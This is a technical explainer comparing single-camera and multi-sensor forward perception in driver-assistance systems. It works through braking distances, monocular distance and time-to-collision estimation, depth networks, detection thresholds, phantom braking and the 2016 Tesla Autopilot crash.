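# One camera or several kinds of sensor in driver-assistance systems

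## What a driver-assistance system has to perceive

A driver-assistance system warns, brakes or steers while a human driver remains responsible for driving. Most of what it does depends on information about the road ahead. Some cars collect this information with only one forward-facing camera behind the windscreen. Others add a radar, a second camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Engineers and manufacturers disagree about how much an additional sensor is worth, and the answer depends first on what the system has to perceive and how early.

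These systems most obviously address rear-end collisions. US police recorded 2,194,000 of them in 2019, nearly a third of all crashes, according to the US rule on emergency braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The European Union has required automatic braking on newly registered cars since July 2024, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025). In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* called it standard on almost all light vehicles.

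### The functions and the driver's part

Four functions depend on forward perception. Forward collision warning tracks the distance and speed of whatever is ahead and alerts the driver by sound, light or vibration, but does not brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when a collision is imminent, and usually also adds force when the driver brakes too gently. Adaptive cruise control adjusts speed to hold a set gap to the vehicle in front. Lane keeping assistance steers the car back when it drifts towards the edge of its lane, while a related function, lane centering, steers continuously.

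Lane functions need to find painted lines, and NHTSA's *Driver Assistance Technologies* describes them as using a camera. A car with lane keeping therefore already has a forward camera. The manufacturer's practical choice is usually whether to rely on that camera alone to measure distance for the brakes or to add radar.

SAE, the engineering body whose standards the car industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, and driver assistance covers the lowest three. At Level 0 the car gives warnings and momentary help. At Level 1 it continuously supports the driver with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both at once. The driver has the same duty at all three levels: "You must constantly supervise these support features," in the words of the SAE chart reproduced in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions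 for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged still has the role of driver, so the duty does not pass to the car.

Published charts differ slightly on where each function belongs. PAVE and NHTSA both list AEB at Level 0, and NHTSA puts lane keeping assistance at Level 1. The text of SAE's standard excludes both functions from its classification because they step in only briefly and do not take over any part of driving on a sustained basis. These differences do not affect how responsibility is divided between the driver and the system.

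### One braking event, step by step

When a car travelling at 80 km/h approaches a van standing in its lane, the system first has to detect the van, which means picking it out of the sensor data as a separate object. It then has to judge what type of object it is. A van, a pedestrian and an overhead sign call for different responses, partly because they move differently and partly because the car can safely pass under the sign.

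Next come distance and closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. From these the system predicts whether and when the two will meet. The usual measure is time to collision, which Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, define as

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_{\text{car}} - v_{\text{target}}}$$

where *d* is the distance to the target and the denominator is the closing speed. A standing van 60 m ahead of a car at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) is 2.7 seconds away. The system must also work out whether the van lies in the car's path at all, since a parked vehicle at the roadside on a bend can have the same time to collision.

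Older systems brake when time to collision falls below a fixed limit. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), by Wang, Zhan and colleagues at the Chinese car maker Li Auto, describes a newer design. A neural network computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the position, velocity, acceleration and heading of the car and every tracked road user over the last 60 frames. It does this 20 times a second, and the car brakes if the score passes a preset threshold.

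This network receives only the list of tracked objects that earlier software has compiled, not camera images or radar echoes. If the van is missing from the list, no later stage can restore it. If the list contains a vehicle that does not exist, that entry looks like any other. Better decision software can compensate for some bad measurements, but it is limited by the quality of the list, which depends first on the sensors.

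The last step is braking. Cellina and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, timed it in March 2026 by driving two recent production cars at a stationary dummy car on a Dutch proving ground. The audible warning came a median of about one second before automatic emergency braking (AEB) began. AEB then went almost immediately from mild braking to a deceleration of more than 5 m/s². Adaptive cruise control tended to brake earlier and more gently for the same dummy, starting with over 3.6 seconds left in a few runs. It braked harder only in roughly the last second.

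### How far ahead the system has to see

The distance a car needs in order to stop has two parts. During a delay *t*, while the system makes up its estimate and the brakes build pressure, the car travels on at full speed *v*. It then slows at a rate *a*:

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of half a second and firm braking of 8 m/s², which presumes a dry road, the sums come out as follows.

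| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Total | Time to collision at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 7 m | 12 m | 19 m | 1.4 s |
| 80 km/h | 11 m | 31 m | 42 m | 1.9 s |
| 120 km/h | 17 m | 69 m | 86 m | 2.6 s |

Between the last two rows, speed increases by half but the distance doubles, because the braking part grows with the square of speed. A slippery road also increases the distance. If the tyres allow only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the car at 80 km/h needs 73 m.

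The system must have recognised the obstacle by these distances. If it recognises a stationary van in its lane at 30 m instead of 42 m, a car travelling at 80 km/h still hits the van at about 50 km/h. Braking removes most of the speed in the final metres, so a small delay in recognition makes the impact much faster.

Closing speed matters as much as distance. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h approaches a vehicle moving at a steady 80 km/h. The car only has to slow by 40 km/h, so the system can wait until the gap is about 13 m to act. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the system must act at 86 m. A system that measures the distance exactly but mistakes a stopped vehicle for a slow one will brake far too late.

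The track results partly fit this arithmetic. A car whose brakes reach 8 m/s² one second before impact can stop from 58 km/h at most. In the standard runs, Cellina and colleagues found that AEB stopped the car every time below 40 km/h and less reliably above that, while cruise control almost always succeeded, though somewhat less often from 80 km/h upward. The samples are small, though. The safety driver had to intervene in four of 20 AEB runs at up to 70 km/h, and the statistical link between speed and failure was too weak to count as a finding.

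The human driver's speed on the approach varied about six times as much in five failed runs as in seven successful ones. The software probably treated the pedal movements as a sign that the driver was in control, and so did not brake. A failure to brake on a test track does not necessarily mean that the car failed to detect the obstacle.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to detect or act on a real hazard. A false alarm is a warning or braking for a hazard that is not there, and drivers call such braking phantom braking. In any system with a trigger threshold, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

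AEB designers have traditionally accepted more misses to keep the rate of false alarms extremely low. *Vision Zero* (2019), a paper that argues for gentler and earlier automatic braking, explains that they do this because an emergency stop is frightening and may cause a collision from behind. The paper adds that manufacturers enabled AEB only at low speeds for the same reason. AEB has since been extended to higher speeds, and the US rule will require it to work at up to 145 km/h.

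The driver's role strengthens the case for this tuning. When AEB misses a van, the driver is still there to brake and is no worse off than in a car without AEB. But the driver has no chance to prevent AEB from braking for nothing, which creates a new danger. With cruise control, a miss means the car holds its speed towards the obstacle until the driver brakes, and a driver with both feet on the floor may be slow to do so.

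Real emergencies are also very rare, so the false-alarm rate has to be tiny. *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2018) followed 1,021 Cadillacs for a year and nearly 12 million miles. Automatic braking or brake support came on about once per 10,000 miles, often for less than a tenth of a second at parking speed, and it never came on in 44 percent of the cars. Automatic braking at full force made up 0.5 percent of events, which works out to six or seven in the whole study.

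By comparison, suppose a system takes 20 decisions a second and one in a million is wrongly "brake". It would make a phantom stop every 14 hours of driving. At an average of 60 km/h, that is nearly twenty phantom stops for every event of any kind that the Cadillacs logged. The figure is only an illustration, because successive decisions are not independent, but it shows why an accuracy that would be excellent in most uses of image recognition is far too low for driver assistance.

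Makers can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of their software in simulation, on 2,000 accident scenarios and 6,000 harmless ones chosen to mislead it. Li Auto's hand-written rules scored 47.5 out of 100 for avoiding or softening collisions and 96.2 for leaving harmless scenes alone. One learned version raised the first score to 62.4 but lowered the second to 81.7, so it missed fewer dangers but raised more false alarms. The final version scored 67.8 and 97.7, reducing both errors because it distinguished dangerous scenes from safe ones more accurately. An additional sensor is worth paying for if it also reduces both errors, by supplying information that the first sensor lacks.

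The errors are hard to count in real traffic. *Improving AEBS Validation* calls false braking a persistent problem and notes that engineers often have to judge by eye whether an activation was justified. Li Auto's staff did this for the first 10 million km, when the software recorded its decisions without braking, and judged more than 100 activations valid for each false one. They reviewed only the moments when the software triggered, so the ratio does not measure misses. Flannagan and colleagues checked indirectly by looking for places where braking recurred, reasoning that a road feature that fools the sensors once should do so again. They found 55 such places, mostly driveways and parking lots, but at each one the same car had braked every time.

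It is still unclear how dangerous phantom braking is in practice. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 into 695,000 Tesla cars after about 300 reports of unexpected deceleration. It closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard and a fall in reports to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). Tesla had issued software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. In November 2026, however, NHTSA asked manufacturers and the public for data on false braking and its risks.

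### The sensors, and what counts as redundancy

A camera records a detailed image in which software can recognise objects and read lane lines. The image contains no direct measurement of distance, so the software has to infer it.

A stereo pair is two cameras a known distance apart that view the same scene. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images. Software uses this shift, called the disparity, to compute how far away the object is.

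Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance by timing the echo. It measures closing speed directly from the Doppler shift, the change in the echo's frequency. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensors and detection methods, singles out radar for use in rain, fog and darkness.

Lidar sweeps the scene with laser light and times the reflections, which yields a detailed three-dimensional map of surfaces.

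People often confuse the terms "single-camera" and "camera-only", which both describe cars without radar or lidar. A single-camera system uses one camera and no other kind of sensor for forward perception. A camera-only system has one or more cameras and no radar or lidar. A car with eight cameras is camera-only but not single-camera, and evidence about one kind of car does not automatically apply to the other.

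Redundancy is having more than one way to detect the same hazard, so that one can fail without the system missing the hazard. A duplicate sensor protects against some failures. For example, if a stone cracks one camera, a second with the same view can carry on. But low sun can dazzle both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as radar, protects against this because glare doesn't affect radio waves. A stereo pair of cameras is between a duplicate and a different kind of sensor, because it adds a way to measure distance that a single camera lacks but still needs the same light.

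Sensors can also be redundant for one task but not for another. Automotive radar cannot detect painted lines, so a car with one camera and one radar has two ways to detect a stopped van but only one way to find its lane.

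## How one camera estimates distance and closing speed

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) gives the example of a blue patch, which might be a distant wall, a nearby poster or the sky through a window. A van 60 m ahead has the same outline in the image as a half-size model of it at 30 m.

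In a simple camera model, an object of width *W* at distance *Z* appears *w* pixels wide, where

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, which describes how strongly the lens and image chip magnify. If *W* and *Z* both double, *w* stays the same, so a sharper image does not help. To get a distance in metres, the software needs another known or assumed length, such as the height of the camera above the road, the width of the vehicle ahead, or the distance the car has driven between two images. A neural network can also learn typical sizes and layouts from examples, which amounts to a large set of such assumptions.

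### Distance from the point where a vehicle meets the road

The camera's height is the easiest of these lengths to know, because the manufacturer can measure it. In *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003) worked out how accurately one camera can estimate distance and closing speed. They also drove a test car with single-camera adaptive cruise control over thousands of miles of highway.

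Suppose the camera looks parallel to a flat road from height *H*. Every point on the road lies *H* metres below the camera's line of sight. The equation above, with *H* in place of *W*, then gives the number of pixels *y* between the horizon and that point in the image. Rearranged, it gives the distance:

$$y = \frac{fH}{Z} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad Z = \frac{fH}{y}$$

The farther away a vehicle is, the closer its wheels appear to the horizon in the camera image. To estimate the distance, the software finds the line where the back of the vehicle meets the road and counts the pixels from there up to the horizon. It then multiplies the camera's height above the road by its focal length in pixels, and divides the result by that count. The method assumes that the road between the camera and the vehicle is flat.

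Differentiating the formula shows how much a small error in *y* matters:

$$\left|\frac{dZ}{dy}\right| = \frac{fH}{y^2} = \frac{Z^2}{fH}$$

For a camera with a focal length of 740 pixels at a height of 1.2 m, an error of one pixel has these effects.

| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Error from one pixel | As a share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 44 | 0.5 m | 2% |
| 44 m | 20 | 2.2 m | 5% |
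| 60 m | 15 | 4.1 m | 7% |
| 90 m | 10 | 9.1 m | 10% |

These figures agree with published ones. *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation* (Adrian, 2025), a summary on an electronics supplier's website, cites Stein and colleagues for distance errors of about 10 percent at 90 m and 5 percent at 44 m.

At 86 m, where a car travelling at 120 km/h has to start braking for a stationary vehicle, an error of one pixel shifts the distance estimate by about 8 m, which the car covers in about a quarter of a second. Newer cameras reduce this error by using image chips with more pixels. Doubling the number of pixels across the same view doubles *f* and halves the error from one pixel.

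### Hills, pitch and hidden wheels

*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the camera supplier Mobileye, lists three main causes of inaccurate distance estimates: an error in locating the vehicle's bottom edge, an error in locating the horizon, and a road that is not a plane. Pixel noise is often a smaller problem than these.

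The horizon moves in the image whenever the car pitches, for example when it brakes or crosses a bump. If the software keeps using the old horizon, a pitch of δ radians puts it wrong by *f*δ pixels. The distance error is then

$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fH}\, f\delta = \frac{Z^2\,\delta}{H}$$

An error of a tenth of a degree in the camera's vertical angle changes the estimated distance by about 5 m at 60 m and 12 m at 90 m. The focal length cancels out of this error, so a camera with more pixels doesn't reduce it. If the camera is mounted a tenth of a degree too high or low, the error is always present until calibration removes it. A wrong value for the camera's height changes every distance by the same percentage. If a heavy load lowers the camera by 5 cm, all distances come out about 4 percent too long.

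Hills can cause much larger errors. Suppose the road is level under the car but climbs at 1 percent ahead of it. At 60 m the surface has risen by 0.6 m, half the camera's height, so the wheels of a van at that distance appear only half as far below the horizon as they should, and the formula returns 120 m. With a 2 percent climb the wheels reach the horizon and the formula returns no distance at all. With a 1 percent descent it returns 40 m. Only a change of slope causes the error, because on a steady slope the car tilts with the road. A system that relies on this formula will therefore brake too late when there is a climb ahead and too early when there is a descent.

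Snow, spray or a dip in the road can hide the line where the wheels touch the ground. The software may pick the lower edge of the bodywork instead. The patent application puts the gap under a typical car at 30 to 40 cm. For the camera in the example, that mistake would make a van 60 m away appear to be 80 to 90 m away.

To find a vehicle's bottom edge more reliably, Mobileye's software searched for the dark patch under the vehicle by day and the strip of road lit by that vehicle's own headlights at night. It favoured edges near the position predicted from earlier images, and discarded an image if shadows or other marks spoiled more than half of the columns it examined.

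The software also estimated the horizon in several ways. Lane lines that are parallel on the road converge in the image at the horizon. Marks on the road surface give another estimate. The software calculated from the car's speed how far the car drove between two images, and only one position of the horizon fits how the marks moved in the image over that distance. An inertial sensor can also measure the car's pitch. The software combined these estimates according to the confidence level of each.

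Park and Hwang (2014) point out in *Robust Range Estimation with a Monocular Camera* that lane lines are less reliable on hills, because the visible lines near the car show the slope of the road there, which may differ from the slope under a vehicle farther away. In their recordings, the horizon moved within a band of 12 pixels on a highway test track and 66 pixels on a town route with a hill. For comparison, in the example above, which used a different camera, the gap between the horizon and the wheels of a van 60 m away was only 15 pixels.

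### Distance from a vehicle's width

If the software knows how wide a vehicle is, it can solve the first equation for distance:

$$Z = \frac{fW}{w}$$

This formula does not use the road or the horizon, so hills, pitch and hidden wheels do not affect it. It is also less sensitive to pixel noise, because a car's width is greater than the camera's height above the road. For a car 1.8 m wide at 60 m, a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by 2.7 m instead of 4.1 m.

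The software has to assume a value for the vehicle's width, *W*. Park and Hwang give a range of 1.4 to 2.6 m for real vehicles, and calculate that a fixed value such as 1.82 m can produce distance errors of up to 30 percent. With that value, the narrowest vehicle at 60 m appears to be at 78 m, and the widest at 42 m. The error is larger for motorcycles. Software can assume a different width for each type of vehicle, but then misidentifying the type also causes an error in the distance.

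The measured width can be wrong too. If another car hides one side of a vehicle, the vehicle looks narrower and therefore farther away. If the vehicle is at an angle, the measured width includes part of its side, so it seems closer. An error in the focal length changes the distance estimates from the width method and the road-contact method by the same proportion.

The patent application from Stein and colleagues combines the two methods. In each image the software calculates the vehicle's real width from its width in pixels and its position on the road:

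$$W = \frac{wH}{y}$$

The software averages its estimates of a vehicle's width over several images, because the width stays the same while the distance keeps changing. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard procedure that updates an estimate with each new measurement and gives noisy measurements less weight. The estimate changes quickly at first and, after a few seconds of tracking, only very slowly. The software then calculates the distance in each new image from the averaged width. For pedestrians it uses height, since a person's width in the image changes as they walk and turn.

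Once the width estimate has settled, a single bump hardly affects the distance. A lasting error, such as a camera that points slightly too high, goes into the average and stays there for some time. A vehicle that has just come into view has no history to average, and if it is far away, both *w* and *y* contain large errors. The combination therefore helps most when the driver has been following a car for a while, and least when a stationary obstacle appears at long range.

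Park and Hwang reversed the calculation by assuming an average width for all vehicles in view and using it to work out where the horizon must be. When several vehicles are in view, the errors from wide and narrow ones partly cancel, but with only one, the method is no better than assuming a fixed width, and the error can again reach 30 percent. On the test track, this method and the older ones were all fairly accurate up to 50 m and less accurate beyond that. The new method should help most on the hill, but Park and Hwang had no measured distances there and could only compare the methods with one another.

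Some known sizes are more reliable than vehicle width. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) uses the characters on licence plates, whose shape is set by regulation. Their height in pixels gives the distance without assumptions about the vehicle or the road. But in an image from a camera with a focal length of 740 pixels, a character 75 mm tall is less than three pixels high at 20 m and less than one at 60 m, so the method needs much higher resolution to work at braking distances on fast roads.

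### Closing speed and time to collision

Unlike radar, a camera cannot measure closing speed directly (Seyffarth, *Design and Analysis of an Image-based ACC Controller*, 2011). The software has to calculate it from changes between images taken at different times, which magnifies every error. If the road-contact method is one pixel out at 60 m, the distance is wrong by about 4 m. If that error appears between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, the closing speed is wrong by about 40 m/s.

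To warn of a collision, however, the software does not need the distance or the closing speed separately. It needs the ratio between them, and it can get this from the rate at which the vehicle's image grows. Dagan, Mano and colleagues (2004), in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, built a warning system on this principle and tried it on highways and test tracks. If the gap shrinks at speed *v*, differentiating *w* = *fW*/*Z* gives the growth of the image, and dividing the width by its growth gives time to collision:

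$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{fWv}{Z^2} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{w}{dw/dt} = \frac{Z}{v} = TTC$$

The focal length and the vehicle's real width both cancel out. The calculation works for narrow cars and wide trucks alike, and it does not require a flat road. If an object's image grows by 10 percent in a fifth of a second, the object will arrive in about two seconds.

The practical difficulty is that the image grows very little between measurements. For example, a car 1.8 m wide, 60 m away and closing at 20 m/s, is 22.2 pixels wide in the image. A tenth of a second later it is at 58 m and 23.0 pixels wide, a growth of less than one pixel. The true time to collision is now 2.9 seconds. If the software measures the growth half a pixel too large, it calculates 1.8 seconds, and if half a pixel too small, 8.3 seconds. Park and Hwang give 2.0 to 2.4 seconds as the usual trigger for a collision warning,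 based on an NHTSA test procedure, so an estimate that varies this much would be useless for deciding when to warn.

The software therefore has to smooth its measurements over time. After half a second the same car is at 50 m and its image has grown by 4.4 pixels. The same half-pixel error now gives a time to collision of between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds, when the true value is 2.5. This smoothing delays the estimate, and the gap shrinks by 10 m in the meantime. Software can reduce the delay by locating edges to a fraction of a pixel, and more pixels across the same view also help. The growth becomes easier to measure as the car gets closer, because the image grows about four times as fast at 30 m as at 60 m.

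Time to collision does not show how hard the car has to brake. To avoid a vehicle that moves at a steady speed, a car has to decelerate at

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2Z} = \frac{v}{2\,TTC}$$

With two seconds left before impact, avoiding a collision requires a gentle constant deceleration of 2.5 m/s² at a closing speed of 10 m/s, but 7.5 m/s² at 30 m/s. If the software knows that the obstacle is stationary, the closing speed is the car's own speed. For a moving vehicle, the software has to estimate the closing speed from the image, which requires a length in metres.

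Adaptive cruise control has the same need because it has to hold a set gap. Seyffarth's design reduced the effect of the noise by using widths in pixels as far as possible. It converted the desired gap into a desired image width, then accelerated or braked according to how far the measured width was from that value and how fast it was growing. The conversion still needed a distance estimate, but used it only in the product of distance and image width. This product is constant for a given vehicle, so the software could smooth it heavily. Seyffarth showed mathematically that the control was stable, but noted that it could not correct a constant error in its input.

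### Distance from the car's own motion

A camera on a moving car takes each image from a slightly different place. Nearby objects shift more between images than distant ones, an effect known as parallax. Software can calculate an object's distance from this shift and how far the camera moved between images, which it works out from the car's speed.

This works poorly for objects straight ahead. A stationary point to the side of the car's path appears *x* pixels from the spot in the image towards which the car is heading. When the car drives forward by *T* metres, the point shifts outwards by

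$$\Delta x = \frac{x\,T}{Z - T}$$

At the spot itself *x* is zero, so nothing moves. Suppose the car drives 2 m towards objects that are 60 m away. With the camera from the earlier examples, a post 5 m to the side of the path shifts by 2.1 pixels, while each side of a stationary car in the same lane shifts by less than 0.4 pixels. The stationary car's image therefore widens by just under 0.8 pixels, the same growth as in the time-to-collision example. So for the obstacle that matters most, the car's own motion adds no new information. A second camera avoids the problem because it views the obstacle from one side.

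The calculation also assumes that the object is standing still. A car ahead that travels at the same speed does not shift or grow in the image, so software that treated it as stationary would calculate an infinite distance. *LiDAR Prompted Spatio-Temporal Multi-View Stereo for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which estimates distance from several images with the help of sparse lidar data, lists driving with little parallax as a common test condition, alongside bad weather and darkness.

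### Distance from a neural network

A depth network takes a single image and estimates the distance at every pixel. Training gradually adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the true distances in many images, which come from lidar, other depth sensors or computer graphics. *FoundationGeo* (2026), for example, used 10.2 million images from 19 datasets. Other networks learn from pairs of images taken by two cameras, or from ordinary video.

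The network learns for itself which cues to use. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) studied the cues used by MonoDepth, a well-known network, by pasting cars into road scenes and changing either their size or their position. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network still estimated its distance fairly well. When they shrank the car but left its wheels in the same place, the estimate did not change. The network had in effect learned the road-contact method, and it had the same weaknesses. When they simulated a change in camera pitch, the network's estimate of the horizon moved by only about 70 percent of the true amount, which changed its estimated distances to obstacles. The network also failed to detect some objects that were not in its training data, such as a refrigerator and a dog, and treated them as flat road.

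Current networks are far larger than that one, but they are still sensitive to the camera's position. *CHARM3R* (2025) examined networks that locate vehicles in three dimensions and found that changing the camera's height produces two opposite errors. As the change increases, distances calculated from the road come out too long, while distances the network has learned to estimate directly come out too short. The CHARM3R method averages the two so that the errors partly cancel. Even so, *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports large losses in simulation. On a strict test of how well the predicted boxes match the vehicles, CHARM3R scored 56 percent at the height used in training, 27 percent with the camera 76 cm higher and 19 percent with it 70 cm lower. Camera heights on a car and a truck can differ by about this much, so a manufacturer cannot simply move a trained network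 from one to the other.

Some designs build the geometry into the network. Tang and Li (2020), in *End-to-End Monocular Range Estimation for Forward Collision Warning*, used the camera's known position to calculate a set of possible distances. The network only had to weight each one. They trained it on distances, not object categories, so it could also estimate the distance to kinds of objects absent from its training data.

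Many published accuracy figures for depth networks leave out the hardest part of the problem, because researchers often rescale the network's output to fit the true distances before calculating the error. A car on the road can't do this because it doesn't have the true distances. *Towards Robust Driving Perception* (2026) explains that there are several ways to rescale the output, and that those with more freedom to adjust it produce lower errors from the same predictions.

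*FoundationGeo* tested networks on two collections of driving images, KITTI and DDAD, that had not been used to train them. A leading network, MoGe-2, had an average error of 18.1 percent on KITTI when it had to give distances in metres. Rescaling its estimates to match the true distances reduced the error to 3.75 percent on KITTI, and from 15.8 to 8.3 percent on DDAD. The network had captured the shape of the scene well but misjudged its overall scale, the same ambiguity that affects the van and its half-size model. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey from September 2026, lists best errors of 4.8 percent on KITTI and 9.4 percent on DDAD, also after alignment with the true distances.

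Part of the scale error comes from unfamiliar cameras. *FoundationGeo* found that networks do worse on images whose focal length was rare in their training data. A car manufacturer knows its camera and can train the network on that camera's images, so it should get better results than those in these tests.

Accuracy also falls with distance. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, recorded traffic in three German cities with lidars that reach beyond 400 m. They tested three current networks without additional training and measured the average error as a share of the true distance.

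| Network | Up to 100 m | 100 to 200 m | Beyond 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | 15% | 52% | 78% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 27% | 48% | 71% |
| UniDAC | 39% | 33% | 57% |

The network that was most accurate at close range was the least accurate beyond 100 m. All three networks began to underestimate distances at 75 to 125 m. The researchers blame the training data, in which most lidar measurements come from nearby surfaces. Underestimating the distance to a vehicle is more likely to cause early braking than a late response.

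These percentages are averages over all the pixels with a lidar measurement, including road and buildings, so they do not show how well a production system measures the distance to the vehicle ahead. Still, learning has not eliminated the errors in single-camera distance estimates. Within 100 m, the best of the three networks had an average error of 15 percent. The road-contact formula has an error of about 10 percent at 90 m if the road is flat and the estimated horizon is off by one pixel.

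A constant scale error does not affect time to collision. If a network overestimates every distance by 15 percent, it also overestimates the closing speed by 15 percent, so the ratio stays correct. Fluctuation in the estimates from image to image is much more harmful. At 60 m, a 2 percent change between estimates a tenth of a second apart is 1.2 m, which looks like a closing speed of 12 m/s. Learned distances therefore need smoothing as much as measured widths do.

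Some designs do not use closing speed. *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*, a review, describes one that warns whenever the estimated distance to an object is less than 15 m. Such a system would give needless warnings in slow traffic, and at 50 km/h its warning would come too late, because the stopping distance is more than 15 m.

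## How one camera decides what an object is

Before software can measure a vehicle's width or locate its wheels, it has to find the vehicle in the image and recognise it as one. A neural network does both. Developers choose a list of object types, called classes, such as car, truck and pedestrian. They then train the network on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and named its class.

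### From image to detection

In a new image, the network picks out candidate regions, which are rectangles that might contain an object. Some networks, such as Faster R-CNN, find these regions first and then classify them. Others, such as YOLO, do both in one pass, which saves time. Both kinds give each region a score between 0 and 1 for every class. If the highest score passes a threshold, the software records a detection of that class. Otherwise it discards the region.

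A simple statistical model shows what the threshold does. In the model, regions without a vehicle score 0 on average and regions with one score 5. Each group's scores follow a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of 1. These are the network's scores before it converts them to values between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Vehicles missed, per 1,000 | False detections, per 100,000 empty regions |
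|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2,275 |
| 3 | 23 | 135 |
| 4 | 159 | 3 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 removes nearly all the false detections, but the system then misses about one vehicle in six. A better network reduces both errors because it moves the two groups of scores further apart. The groups move closer together when the image is worse. For example, if fog lowers the vehicles' average score from 5 to 3.5, the same software with a threshold of 3 misses 309 vehicles in 1,000 instead of 23.

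Software also waits for a detection to recur before it acts. Suppose a network detects a real vehicle in 90 percent of frames and one that isn't there in 1 percent, and the software requires three detections in the last five frames. If the frames were independent, it would confirm the real vehicle 99 percent of the time and the false one about once in 100,000 times. At 20 frames a second, the wait is at least a tenth of a second, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about 2 m.

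A shadow that resembles an obstacle in one frame will usually resemble it in the next, and in that case waiting for later frames to confirm the obstacle only delays the false alarm. Many of the drivers who complained of phantom braking in Teslas described sunshine and shadows on the road, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the agency's investigation. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while cruise control was on. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, nearly all of them in Tesla's own records, and no collisions.

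Some of the pattern in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. The timing suggests that removing radar may have contributed, but it doesn't show how much. Complaints to NHTSA also rose with news coverage.

### One label, two judgements

Driver-assistance software uses an object's class to help decide whether the car should brake, because a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a signpost, may step into the road. In a single-camera system, the class also affects the estimated distance, since the software uses the class to choose an assumed size and to decide which edge of the object touches the road.

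If the network labels a motorcycle 0.8 m wide as a car, and the software assumes a width of 1.8 m, a motorcycle standing 40 m ahead appears to be 90 m away. A car travelling at 80 km/h needs 42 m to stop, so it should already be braking, but the software calculates that it has more than twice that distance. The calculated distance can also be wrong when the label is correct. A child 1.2 m tall is a pedestrian, but if the software assumes an adult's height of 1.7 m, a child 19 m away appears to be 27 m away.

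Mistaking the edge that touches the road can do more damage. The lower edge of a box drawn around a car from behind is close to the line where the tyres meet the road. The lower edge of a trailer's side may be a metre above the road. If the software treats an edge at height *h* as the point of contact, a camera at height *H* gives

$$Z_{\text{est}} = Z\,\frac{H}{H-h}$$

If the camera is 1.2 m above the road and the software treats an edge 1 m above the road as touching it, the estimated distance is six times the true distance, so a trailer 60 m away appears to be 360 m away. The trailer's wheels touch the road, but they may be many metres to one side, and the software has to recognise that they belong to the same object.

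Calculating time to collision from the growth of the object's image avoids these errors, because the object's real size cancels out. The software must still detect the object and follow it for several frames.

### Objects outside the training classes

A network can only assign the classes its developers defined. A mattress or a strip of tyre on the road may have no class at all. An overturned truck has a class, but the camera sees its roof or underside, which few training images contain. The network may then give it a low score for every class, or a high score for the wrong one. Van Dijk and de Croon found the same weakness in a depth network, which treated a refrigerator as flat road.

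A fatal crash in 2016 involved a system built mainly to recognise the backs of vehicles. On 7 May that year a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a Florida highway when a truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the side of the semitrailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and lane centering, was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found no record that the system had detected the truck. The system gave no warning and did not brake.

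The car had a radar as well as a forward camera, and Tesla had designed both for rear-end collisions. The camera's processor, supplied by Mobileye, classified targets using a large collection of images of vehicle rears, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The side of a trailer was not a valid target in that collection. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was moving across the car's path.

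The system also required both sensors to agree before it braked automatically. According to the NTSB, cruise control could brake for an object that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. Like a higher threshold, such a rule prevents false alarms but causes more misses. NHTSA noted that Tesla and its competitors had designed their classification software to avoid braking unnecessarily.

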